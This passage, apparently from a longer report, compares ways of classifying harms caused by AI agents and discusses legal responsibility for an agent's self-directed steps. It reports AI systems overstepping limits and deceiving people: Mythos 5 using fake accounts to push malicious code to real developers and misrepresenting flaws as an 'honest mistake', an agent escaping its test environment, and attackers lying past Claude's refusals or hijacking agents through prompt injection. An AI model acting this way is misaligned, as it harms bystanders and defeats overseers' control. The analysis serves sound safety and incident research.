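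The lead author mostly agreed, and by then had lost some faith in the categories. The author wrote that things can go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. One could still call a case misuse if it was mostly malice and structural if it was mostly incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means, and sorting cases this way seemed more confusing than helpful.

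The payroll theft had all three kinds of cause: the thief's malice, the careless reuse of a password, and perhaps the decision to save money by running one server instead of two. A second server would help the clinic much more than knowing which cause was largest. It would also have protected the clinic from a different thief, or from an honest tester's agent that had escaped its test environment.

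## Mixed categories and multi-part codes

The payroll theft had three kinds of cause, and a classification doesn't have to pick one. Some researchers keep the familiar categories but let a case belong to several at once, or decide in advance which category a particular mixture belongs in. Others replace the single label with a few separate facts about each case, such as who acted, whether anybody intended the harm, and what kind of harm it was.

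Mixed categories and multi-part codes are worth using only if two people would classify the same case the same way, the classification still holds when investigators learn more, and it helps someone decide what to do.

### Adding countermeasures together

Shah and colleagues advise combining the countermeasures from every area that a case falls into, because their four areas can overlap. They leave to later research whether some mixtures need their own countermeasures.

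For the payroll theft, the safeguards against misuse include the refusals, vetting and account monitoring that developers already use. They also include security to stop criminals from stealing the model, and help for defenders, such as using AI to quickly repair flaws in critical infrastructure. The safeguards against misalignment add better training and the precautions one would take against an untrusted insider.

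Adding the lists together helps less here because many precautions against a misaligned agent depend on whoever runs it wanting to restrain it. A company that distrusts its own agent can cut it off from important machines and have somebody approve its riskier actions. The thief wants his agent to reach as much as possible, and he controls the server it runs on. The only precautions left are those the developer builds into the model or applies on its own computers. If the thief has downloaded the model, only the built-in ones remain.

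A mixture like this might therefore need its own countermeasure. For example, a developer could train a model to avoid damaging bystanders' systems even when an attack appears to be authorized. The espionage group got past Claude's refusals by lying, and once such a lie works, the model's training to refuse no longer protects bystanders.

### When somebody releases an uncontrolled agent

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides possible catastrophes by their main cause. In malicious use, the cause is someone's intent to do harm. In an AI race, the cause is structural, because competition pushes companies and governments to deploy unsafe systems. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them. With rogue AIs, the cause is internal, and the difficulty is controlling a system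 more intelligent than people.

Hendrycks and colleagues classified deliberately setting an uncontrolled agent loose as malicious use. Their example was ChaosGPT, an open-source project that appeared a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. It bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent with instructions to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. ChaosGPT compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets to try to influence people. Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as a warning because it could not make workable long-term plans, hack computers or spread.

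The international review that Bengio led in 2026 covers much the same act under malfunctions, in its discussion of people who instruct an AI system to undermine human control. Both placements make sense, because Hendrycks and colleagues classified the danger by how it begins, while that part of the 2026 review deals with what happens once nobody can control the system.

The placement affects which remedies come to mind. Under malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that developers screen their customers, offer dangerous abilities only through supervised cloud services, and build systems to detect unusual behaviour. Screening and supervised access have to work before someone releases an agent, because if a more capable successor to ChaosGPT escaped, finding the person who started it would not bring it back under control.

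"Malicious" is also a loose description of some people in this category. Hendrycks and colleagues include those who might free an agent because they believe AI should succeed humanity, or because they think it deserves the same rights as people. Someone with the second belief may not want anyone to get hurt, and by Byrnes's test the resulting harm would be an accident. The same part of the paper discusses a research team that publishes a powerful biological model out of excitement about its benefits and so makes it available to terrorists. Autumn-27 was in a somewhat similar position after publishing ARTEX for authorised tests. These people have very different motives, but limits on access could stop them or the people who use what they publish.

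### Tool or threat actor

A case can change category partway through. As long as an operator can direct, alter and stop an agent, the agent is the operator's tool. If the operator permanently loses those powers, the agent becomes a threat actor, the security industry's term for a person or group that carries out attacks. To keep operating for long, it would have to find its own computers and money and evade the people trying to shut it down.

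An operator could lose control in several ways. The agent might drift, meaning that it departs from the operator's goal, whatever the developer intended. For example, a program sent to disrupt a foreign military network might spread to civilian systems and shut down hospitals. An opponent might take over the channel the operator uses to send commands. Or many agents, each working as designed, might interact so that nobody can control the result.

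The distinction is useful in practice because arresting an agent's operator will usually stop the attack if the agent is a tool, but will not stop it if the agent is a threat actor that the person no longer operates.

The distinction is less useful for the attacks on record, since almost all of them involve tools. The payroll thief still had control while he slept, because he could have woken up and stopped the agent. The operator of exploit_agent gave no further instructions after starting it, but nothing Google published suggests the operator could not have switched it off. The word "tool" therefore covers both an agent whose operator approves every command and one that has chosen its own steps for a month.

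Outsiders can also find it hard to tell when an agent has stopped being a tool. An agent whose operator has died might send exactly the same traffic as the day before. A defender would have no way to notice the change, although it would matter a great deal to the police.

### The MIT codes for entity, intent and timing

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) took the other approach and broke the label into parts. In *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they collected 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks and gave each risk three codes where the description allowed it.

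The code for entity records whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the risk. "Other" covers risks that arise from the interaction between the two and risks whose cause is unclear in the source. The code for intent records whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. The code for timing records whether the harm comes before or after the developer deploys the model. Each code has three values, so there are 27 possible combinations.

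The researchers coded 1,480 of the risks, or 86 per cent. Another 136 descriptions gave too little information, and 87 did not describe a risk.

| Code | Values, as shares of the coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

These percentages are shares of the risks that people have written about, and a risk that nobody has seen happen counts as much as one that happens every day. The 42 per cent for AI is therefore not the share of harm that AI systems cause.

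The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline* applies the same codes to real events, using a language model to classify every report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The share of incidents coded as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans rather than AI. About half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and the share involving fraud and scams has also grown every year. A person who clones a relative's voice to ask for money makes nearly all the decisions. The trend therefore probably reflects the spread of such scams more than anything about agents, and it is weak evidence against the idea that AI systems are making more of the choices. The reports also come from volunteers, who may notice some harms more than others.

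Before choosing any codes for the payroll case, the coder has to decide whether the theft and the clinic's closure are one incident or two. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists where a single incident begins and ends as an unsettled question. If the coder makes one record, the intentional theft and the unintended closure have to share a code for intent.

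With two records, the theft is fairly easy to code. The man's goal and the agent's choices produced it together, so the entity is "other". The harm was intentional and happened after deployment. For the closure, the entity could be "AI", because the agent chose to shut down the machine, or "other", because it did so for the man. The intent depends on whose goal the coder considers, since the definition refers only to "a goal". The man did not expect the clinic to close, but the agent may have expected it if the clinic's name was in files it had read.

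The value "other" mixes cases in which a human and an AI system clearly acted together with cases in which nobody knows who acted. A researcher who wanted to study attacks by criminals and their agents would have to go through all the entries coded "other", a fifth of the database, by hand. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each risk to a human or an AI system simplifies reality, and report that the existing taxonomies rarely included a theory of how the two interact.

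### Where the danger came from, what the agent did and whom it hurt

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a set of codes made specifically for agents. It also presents a family of small models, also called AgentDoG, that read the record of an agent's actions and assign the codes. The researchers objected to earlier lists that treated "prompt injection" and "unauthorised access" as alternatives. Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) is a source of danger, and unauthorised access is something an agent does as a result, so a single case can easily involve both.

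They therefore classified three things separately. One is the risk source, or where the danger entered, which has eight possible values. A user may give malicious instructions or paste in text that contains hidden ones. The agent may read hidden instructions on a web page, or read false information. A tool may have a misleading description, behave maliciously or return corrupted results. The fault may also lie within the agent, in its reasoning or its choice of tools.

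The failure mode is what the agent did wrong. The 14 possible values include acting without confirmation or beyond the agent's authority, planning badly, giving a tool the wrong settings, and writing a malicious program. Finally, the coder chooses one of ten kinds of real-world harm, such as harm to privacy, money, health, public services or the security of computer systems. That makes 8 × 14 × 10, or 1,120, possible combinations.

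In one of the laboratory's examples, a user asks an assistant to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The assistant finds three contacts with that name, guesses that the user means a colleague, and sends the money without asking. A coder can record that an internal failure led to an action without confirmation, and that the harm was financial. "Accident" would also be correct, but the developer couldn't learn from that label that the assistant needs to ask when a name is ambiguous.

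The payroll case is harder to code. The harm from the clinic's closure is to a public service, or to health if patients suffered. The failure mode could be an action beyond the agent's authority or a plan that overlooked foreseeable consequences. Each trace gets only one main value for each code, so the coder has to choose either the user's malicious instruction or a failure within the agent as the risk source. People who disagree about whether the thief or the agent was the cause will therefore also disagree about the risk source.

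The codes also omit the agent's surroundings. The risk source has no value for an old password that still works or for two businesses sharing one server, although the structural view treats such conditions as important causes. The laboratory designed the codes to diagnose agents, and they work best when the goal is to repair the agent.

### Hijacked agents

An outsider can use prompt injection to turn an innocent operator's agent against the operator or other people. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes this kind of hijacking in its 2026 list for agentic applications.

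*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a test of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Friendly testers sent an email whose hidden instructions caused the assistant to disclose sensitive information without its user's knowledge. In an example from *AgentDoG*, a job applicant writes in a résumé that the automatic check has already succeeded. The recruiter's assistant treats the sentence as an instruction and schedules an interview.

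Hijacking is hard to classify when the only categories are misuse and accident. In the résumé case, someone acts dishonestly, but that person is neither the operator nor the developer and may never have used the agent. If a newspaper reported that a company's agent had been misused, many readers would suspect the company.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind describe misuse in two ways that classify this case differently. Their short definition requires the *user* to instruct the system to cause harm, which the recruiter did not do. A later passage describes misuse as any human deliberately using the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, which would cover the applicant. If a coder follows the short definition, the case looks like a mistake, because the agent lacked a relevant fact. But the paper recommends ordinary safety engineering for mistakes because they involve no adversary,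 and in this case the applicant is an adversary.

Separate codes handle this much better. In the MIT scheme, a coder could record that a human acted intentionally after deployment, but not which human. The AgentDoG codes have different values for instructions hidden in what an agent reads and for instructions from a malicious user. Li and colleagues also make this distinction, and note that hidden instructions can be in text, an image or a database, or can arrive in a message from another agent that an attacker has already compromised.

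The difference matters because closing the recruiter's account would punish the victim. The recruiter needs an agent that reads résumés without following instructions in them.

### The five recorded cases under each scheme

The table shows the five recorded cases classified under each scheme's definitions. The MIT code for intent is based on the operator's goal. Many entries are matters of judgement, and some depend on facts that investigators have not established.

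| Case | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Tool or threat actor | Slattery and colleagues: entity, intent, timing | *AgentDoG*: source, failure, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Misuse; also misalignment if Claude overlooked clear signs of the lie | Malicious use | Tool | Human; intentional; after deployment | Malicious user; misuse of tools; privacy |
| Cairn campaign | Misuse; also misalignment if the models recognised the crime | Malicious use | Tool | Other; intentional; after deployment | Malicious user; misuse of tools; system security |
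| exploit_agent | Misuse; also misalignment if the models recognised the crime | Malicious use | Tool, as far as anyone knows | Other; intentional; after deployment | Malicious user; writing malicious programs; privacy |
| Hugging Face | Misalignment or mistake, depending on what the agent knew | Organisational risk or rogue AI | Unclear, since the agent had escaped its test environment | AI; unintentional; before deployment if OpenAI had not yet released the models | Internal failure; action beyond its authority; system security |
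| Gym waitlist | Mistake or misalignment, depending on what the assistant knew | None, since the scheme covers catastrophes | Tool | AI; unintentional; after deployment | Internal failure; action without confirmation; unfair allocation |

The three malicious campaigns receive almost the same codes under every scheme, even though their operators made very different shares of the decisions. The espionage campaign's operators approved each escalation, while the operator of exploit_agent apparently approved nothing after starting it. Only the MIT entity code can reflect this difference, and only if the coder thinks that approving the escalations makes the espionage campaign "human". A coder who thinks that setting the goal is enough would code all three as "human". None of the schemes has a field for who chose the targets or whether anyone approved the steps, which is how these campaigns differ.

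Separate codes are especially useful for classifying the Hugging Face attack. A single label would have to be either "accident", which would omit that OpenAI had asked for hacking, or "misuse", which would misstate what OpenAI wanted. The separate codes record that the agent did more than the test allowed and that the harm was the same kind as in the Cairn campaign. The attack was also unusual because it happened before the model's release, when people generally think of a model as fairly harmless.

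The entries for intent would change if the coder considered the agent's goal. OpenAI's agent presumably expected to get into the systems it attacked, and the gym assistant presumably expected the stranger to lose the place. Both outcomes would then count as intentional in the MIT sense, although no person wanted them. Anyone adding up codes from different teams should first check how each team read the MIT definition.

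### Would two coders agree?

The little evidence available suggests that people agree more easily about the harm than about how it came about. Coders for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, independently classified a random sample of 150. Their agreement before discussion was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on the failure mode. When an agent carries out an attack, the harm is usually undisputed, and it is harder to determine who caused it and how.

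Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the MIT codes on a larger scale in *RiskNet*. They collected 2,285 incidents from news reports and had two experts code each one for entity, intent and timing. They dropped the value "other", so an attack by a criminal using an agent had to be coded as either human or AI. Their figures for entity are therefore not comparable with those of Slattery and colleagues.

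The experts reached a kappa of 0.74. Kappa is a common measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. By the usual standard, 0.74 is substantial agreement. However, a language model had suggested labels before the experts began. Two people who start from the same suggestion tend to agree more than two who start from nothing, so 0.74 may overstate how reliable the codes are.

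The correction for chance matters particularly for timing because, in the MIT timeline, no more than a few per cent of incidents in any year happened before deployment. If two coders each marked 97 per cent of incidents as "after", they would agree on 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94 per cent, by chance alone. If they actually agreed on 95 per cent, kappa would be only about 0.14, so the 95 per cent figure would be very weak evidence that they coded timing reliably.

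Zhang and colleagues also trained language models to assign the codes and compared the results with the experts' labels. The best score for timing was 94 per cent, but the same model did badly on a measure that falls when a model misses the rarer labels. The best model for intent was right 79 per cent of the time, and the best for entity (whether a human or an AI system caused the harm) was right 82 per cent of the time. Models without the extra training got the entity right in only 65 to 69 per cent of cases, even though it has only two possible values.

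The team then used one of its trained models to label all 54,386 incidents in the collection. That model had been right about the entity 80 per cent of the time. If it did equally well across the collection, nearly 11,000 incidents have the wrong entity. Such errors may partly cancel out in a chart of trends, but they matter to anyone looking up a particular case. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the labels to formally judge individual incidents.

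A smaller trial seems more encouraging. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight language models classified ten incidents. The models did best on the codes for cause, where every model matched the experts' agreed answer clearly more often than the two experts had matched each other. However, this also means that the experts, working separately, disagreed often enough for the models to exceed their rate of agreement. The comparison rests on 30 judgements, three for each incident.

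The Shanghai laboratory's codes have more values, so one would expect more disagreement. To build a test set, the laboratory gave 500 artificial records of agents at work to four language models from different companies. The models disagreed on 227 of them, and only about whether the agent had behaved safely. Two human experts then independently reviewed each of the 227, and a third settled disputes.

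On the unsafe records, the best general-purpose model identified the risk source correctly 42 per cent of the time, the harm 38 per cent and the failure mode (what the agent had done) 22 per cent. The laboratory's own models probably had an advantage, because the laboratory had trained them on records from the same process that produced the test. They scored up to 82 per cent on the source and 59 per cent on the harm, but still no more than about 32 per cent on the failure mode.

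None of this measures agreement on real attacks by agents with criminal operators. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders can apply their codes reliably. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed reasonable people would classify the same incident differently.

### When investigators learn more

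Separate codes are easier to correct when the account of an incident changes, because a coder can change one and leave the rest. When Anthropic decided in September 2026 that its models' attacks during testing were misalignment and not mainly operational failures, a single label would have had to change completely. In the Shanghai codes, the risk source might change from misleading information in the test environment to a failure within the agent. The codes for the stolen data and deleted records would stay the same, so a count of harms made in July would still be correct.

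Facts about the operator are especially likely to change. Google has not named the operator of exploit_agent. Attackers sometimes run agents on access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so the first name an investigator finds may belong to a victim. A record of "misuse by the customer" would then be false and could hurt that customer. A coder who had recorded the harm but left the operator's intent open would not need to retract anything.

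Sidhu and colleagues describe an earlier taxonomy of AI failures in which coders show how sure they are by marking each label "known" or "potential". This scheme seems well suited to agent attacks, where the harm may be known within a day but the operator's purpose may not be known for a year, if ever. It would also let a coder record a possible misalignment in the Cairn campaign without claiming that the models understood what they were doing.

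Categories can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a taxonomy based on the technical methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories solves that problem but makes old and new records harder to compare. Codes for intent and harm should last longer than codes for technical failures, since intentional harms such as wage theft will continue whatever software people use. The code for timing may become outdated because, as Slattery and colleagues note, developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update their models in repeated cycles, which leaves no single moment of deployment.

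### From a code to a decision

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that a taxonomy nobody can put into practice is useful only as a glossary. They work for Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their main example is a good one. In published tests, an early version of GPT-4 revealed none of the email addresses when simply asked for them, 51 per cent when the prompt included one example of such a disclosure, and 84 per cent when it included three. The risk is labelled a privacy leak in every case, so a developer needs the separate figures to see how much a single example weakens the model's safeguards.

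Galdon Clavell and colleagues also set different limits for different mechanisms, so the code for how something happened directly affects how seriously they rate it. If a model repeats addresses memorised in training, they give the worst rating once it does so 30 per cent of the time. If it reveals addresses that a user has typed in, the limit is 60 per cent, because that user at least has some idea of the exposure.

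By this standard DeepMind's areas do well, since they began as lists of countermeasures. The Shanghai codes do well for people who build agents, because hidden instructions in an email need a different fix from a faulty plan. The MIT codes are less directly tied to decisions. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards, but they propose no matching remedy for "other", which would include most attacks by a criminal and an agent together.

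These schemes are of little use to a company that wants to keep agents out. It would most like to know how the attacker got in, whether through a stolen password, an old, unpatched flaw, or a supplier's forgotten website. The schemes for AI risk generally don't record such details, but existing security catalogues do, so a useful record of an attack by an agent would draw on both.

### Why keep three simple categories

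The terms "misuse", "accident" and "structural risk" are still useful for explaining AI harm to the public, even with so many codes available, because most people who need these words will never code an incident. If a legislator or newspaper reader imagines a villain behind every AI disaster, as Byrnes's newcomers did, the word "accident" corrects that error more quickly than a code could.

Detailed codes also need many cases before they are useful. Sorting the five recorded cases into 1,120 combinations would leave at least 1,115 combinations empty, and the rest would hold too few cases to reveal a pattern. With three categories, five cases are at least enough to show that agents can do similar harm with and without a malicious operator.

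Sidhu and colleagues doubt that any set of categories can cover every incident without overlap and still be detailed enough to be informative. But they argue that several taxonomies can exist side by side. If two laws define an incident differently, a company may not know what it has to report, so somebody eventually has to reconcile them. Taxonomies don't need reconciling when they answer different questions about the same event, so the public can have simple categories while investigators keep detailed codes.

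The simple categories are most misleading when people treat them as mutually exclusive. Manheim's phrase "an accident during misuse" avoids this. Labeling each harm separately, as in Byrnes's question, also helps, as does saying who misused the agent. A reporter could then write that a thief misused an agent to steal a payroll, and that the agent accidentally closed a clinic while hiding evidence of the theft. In the résumé case, the reporter would write that an applicant misused the recruiter's agent, which takes a few more words but doesn't accuse the recruiter.

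## Does the operator's intention cover steps the operator never chose?

Saying that a thief misused an agent and that the agent accidentally closed a clinic leaves open how much of the agent's work that night counts as the thief's own doing. People who call such cases misuse attribute all of it to him because every step served his purpose, while those who call them accidents attribute to him only the results he wanted. Sorting the agent's steps by what the operator had in mind when he started it helps to compare the two positions.

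An ordered step is one the operator specified or approved. A foreseen step is one he left to the agent but expected. A foreseeable step is one he did not think of, though a reasonable person in his position would have expected something like it. An unforeseeable step is one no reasonable person in his position would have expected. The last three kinds are self-directed.

### One hundred steps

Suppose the payroll theft takes 100 steps. The man ordered three of them: logging in to the payroll system, changing the destination account and releasing the payment. He foresaw another 25, expecting the agent to read the company's public pages, look for weak points and try some passwords. Another 64 were foreseeable, including the break-in at the outside firm. The last eight were unforeseeable. In them, the agent gets a technician who is working late out of the firm's building by posing as a caller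 and reporting a gas leak to the fire service.

Of the 64 foreseeable steps, 60 only advance the theft. The other four damage machines that unconnected people depend on, and one of the four closes the clinic.

| Rule for assigning steps to the operator | Steps assigned | Steps left out |
|---|---|---|
| What he specified or approved | 3 | All 97 self-directed steps |
| What he specified, approved or actually expected | 28 | The foreseeable and unforeseeable steps |
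| What led to results he wanted (Byrnes's test for an accident) | 88 | The four that damage bystanders' machines and the eight behind the false alarm |
| What a reasonable person would have expected | 92 | The eight behind the false alarm |
| Everything done towards his goal (the misuse view) | 100 | None |

The numbers are invented, so the proportions aren't evidence. But the last three rules agree about every step that only advances the theft, and differ only on steps that hurt someone outside it. Under the two narrowest rules, less is counted against a thief who gives vague orders, so few people would want to judge him by those rules alone. The structural view is compatible with any of the rules. Its supporters would ask how many of the 100 steps depended on an old password or a shared machine.

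Real steps are harder to sort, because the class depends on how one describes the step. Almost anybody could have predicted that the agent would try to cover its tracks, but nobody could have predicted that it would do so by shutting down one particular machine at ten past three in the morning. Every self-directed step is unforeseeable if it is described precisely enough, and hardly any are if the description is loose enough. Courts that decide claims for damages in England and Australia deal with this by asking whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, without requiring that anyone could have predicted exactly how it came about. Under that test, the thief would have to answer for the harm to the clinic if the relevant kind of harm is damage to bystanders' computers, but perhaps not if it is patients being turned away.

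What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. In July 2026 AISI, the British testing institute, let its agents use the internet so that they could download tools. Mythos 5 used that access against real people, which AISI had not expected. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving anyone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It wrote afterwards that the extent and severity of the behaviour went beyond what it had anticipated, and it now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. An operator who ran the same test today could hardly call the result unforeseeable.

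Some of the agents' actions would probably still surprise most operators. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

### Acting through somebody else

People commit crimes through other people, so lawyers have long had to decide whether the principal is responsible when the helper does something the principal never chose. They use the ideas of innocent agency, responsibility for natural and probable consequences, and remoteness of causation.

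Innocent agency means using someone who lacks guilt as an instrument. An adult who sends a small child into a shop to steal is guilty of the theft. The adult can be guilty even if the instrument doesn't follow the plan. In an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where her own five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although the poison reached the baby in a way she had not chosen.

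The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that people's plans are normally partial, which is a reason why an intention might cover steps the person never chose. Someone can firmly intend to be in another city on Friday but wait until Thursday to choose between the train and the car. On this account, the thief intended to get into the payroll system by some means, and the agent supplied the means. But Bratman was describing one person who completes her own plan and drops any option that conflicts with her other commitments. The thief's agent completed his plan without knowing what he would have refused to do, and he might have abandoned the theft rather than send a fire crew to a false alarm.

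The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy applied innocent agency to AI in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). In one of his examples, a programmer designs a factory robot to set fire to the factory at night. In another, the owner of a servant robot orders it to assault any intruder, which Hallevy thought no different from setting a dog on a trespasser. In both cases, the human is the perpetrator and the robot is an instrument. He considered the doctrine unsuitable when an AI system decides to commit an offence based on its own accumulated knowledge or experience.

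An agent that makes plans soon goes beyond that limit. It also fits badly with the usual reason for calling a helper innocent, which is ignorance. The nurse was innocent because she didn't know what was in the bottle. The payroll agent may have much more information about the theft than the thief does, and a human helper who knew that much would be an accomplice. If the agent is innocent, it must be for the reason a child is, that it cannot bear guilt. That reason holds however much the agent plans, so innocent agency can still cover the theft. But it helps little with the false alarm, a separate offence that the man never had in mind.

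Under the rule of natural and probable consequences, which American courts have used widely, a person who takes part in one crime is also responsible for a partner's further crime if it was a likely result of the first. A Californian named Thomas Luparello asked friends to find out where his former lover was living, and told them he wanted the information at any cost. They shot and killed a man who had not told them. In 1986 an appeal court upheld Luparello's conviction for murder, although he was not there and had not asked for a killing. His request would look much like a prompt if it were given to an AI agent.

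Hallevy applied this rule to cases in which an AI system commits an offence that nobody planned. If a programmer or user had no criminal aim but should have foreseen the offence, Hallevy would hold that person liable for negligence, if the law punishes that offence when someone commits it negligently. If the person was already using the system to commit one crime and it committed another, he would hold them liable for the second as though they had intended it. In his example, a programmer sends an AI system to carry out a violent bank robbery, without programming it to kill, and it kills someone who resists. Hallevy thought negligence was too weak a charge for that programmer.

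Under Hallevy's approach, the payroll thief would be liable for every crime among the 92 steps that he ordered, foresaw or should have foreseen. Critics object that this rule punishes people as if they had intended what they only failed to predict. Britain's Supreme Court rejected a similar rule in 2016, holding that foreseeing a partner's crime is evidence of intent to assist it but does not amount to that intent.

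It is also hard to decide what is probable when an agent is involved. Mythos 5 took action against real outsiders in about one in five of AISI's runs. After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts from the company's records that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents from Anthropic's hacking exercises and nothing else as severe. A harmful step can therefore be very unlikely across an agent's work in general but quite likely on a hard, unsupervised hacking task, which is the kind of task the thief had set his agent.

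Investigators can rerun an agent from a chosen point and count how often it takes the same harmful step. There was no comparable way to measure how likely Luparello's friends were to shoot. However, a simulated rerun may not match the conditions of the original incident, and few operators will have seen such counts before they start the agent.

Remoteness of causation limits how far responsibility extends along a chain of events. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the chain. Britain's highest court reasoned the same way in a 2007 case in which a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another adult, who injected himself and died. It held that the supplier had not caused the death in the sense needed for manslaughter, because the other man had chosen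 to inject himself.

If an agent's planning counts as free, deliberate and informed, the operator's responsibility shrinks as agents improve. A thief with a clumsy agent would answer for more than a thief with a capable one, which is hard to defend. If an agent's planning never counts, nothing the agent does can break the chain of causation, and only foreseeability limits the thief's responsibility for the 100 steps. The second option seems better because when a human choice breaks the chain, the person who made it can usually answer for what follows. If the payroll agent's decision to report a gas leak broke the chain, no person would be there to answer for what followed.

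### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that much of the law makes liability depend on intention, and that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If courts kept looking for an intention, anyone could escape liability by having a program do the work. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose treating AI programs as agents that act for people, lack intentions and create risks. They would hold the programs to objective standards instead of looking for intentions. In practice, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs would have to meet those standards.

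A court can apply an objective standard without finding out what anyone was thinking, because the standard concerns what someone did and what a reasonable person would have expected. One version presumes that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Another requires a level of conduct, such as reasonable care, or makes someone pay for harm however careful they were. Ayres and Balkin hold that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

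Ayres and Balkin's main examples are defamation and copyright. American law makes it hard for public figures to sue over false statements, so that journalists don't censor themselves. They point out that a program has no freedom to protect and that nobody can frighten it into silence. In their view, a program that invents an accusation is more like a badly designed product than a careless reporter. For copyright, they would require companies to take reasonable steps to reduce infringement, even though no company can eliminate it.

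The presumption about foreseeable consequences suits the payroll case well. It attributes 92 steps to the thief, and it would not matter whether he or the agent had thought about bystanders. A duty of reasonable care fits him badly, because nobody can release an agent into somebody else's payroll system with reasonable care. That duty makes more sense for those acting lawfully, such as a company that sells access to a model or an institute that tests one.

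Planning is also a problem for objective standards, because someone has to decide what a reasonable person would have expected of a new kind of system. The answer also depends on who is being judged, since a developer that has watched its model invent fake supporters in a test can foresee things that a first-time user cannot. The company that trained the thief's agent might have been able to foresee the eight false-alarm steps even if the thief could not. Ayres and Balkin can accept this result because they want incentives for everyone in the chain, but it means that no single count of foreseeable steps applies to every party.

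### What Mythos 5 could say about its target

Under an objective standard, what the agent understood doesn't affect the operator's liability, but it does matter when deciding whether the harm came from misalignment or a mistake. It also mattered to Hallevy, who thought an AI system could in principle be criminally liable itself, because he took knowledge to mean receiving and understanding facts, and intention to mean having a purpose. AISI's investigation of its July test is the most detailed attempt so far to find out what an agent understood while it was attacking someone.

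AISI asked Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. When permitted methods failed, the model turned to a real software project it had found on GitHub. It hid its connection to get past the site's sign-up checks, opened an account, submitted malicious code and wrote to the project's developers as though it were a person. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer found problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them, and tried to put the malicious code back. It was still pressing the developers when it reached its output limit. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but in its reasoning it had called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

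Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the model would have stopped if it had had better information. Long tasks generate more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then made up to 16 further edits, each making it clearer that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. For example, separate edits added that the developer's account was older than the exercise, that the model was on the live internet, and that a compromised project would have consequences for real people.

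The researchers let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced the results of the model's commands, so nobody could get hurt. They ran this 25 times with no edits, 25 times with two edits, and so on up to 16 edits. They counted the attack as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the developer. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it about the developer and the limits of the task.

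Once about four edits were in place, most of Mythos 5's answers were that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 edits.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack the developers and to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Providing 16 facts had not had this effect, which suggests that what the model was allowed to do affected its behavior more than who would get hurt. But a prohibition is not reliable either. XenoSpectrum reports that a faulty prompt put part of the network off limits in ten runs of the original test, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack that part in seven of them. A thief who tells his agent to leave bystanders alone makes damage to them less likely, but he still has reason to expect some.

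Most of the other models in the replays behaved similarly, though less consistently. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often continued an attack that they said, when asked, would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The results depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models, including Mythos 5.

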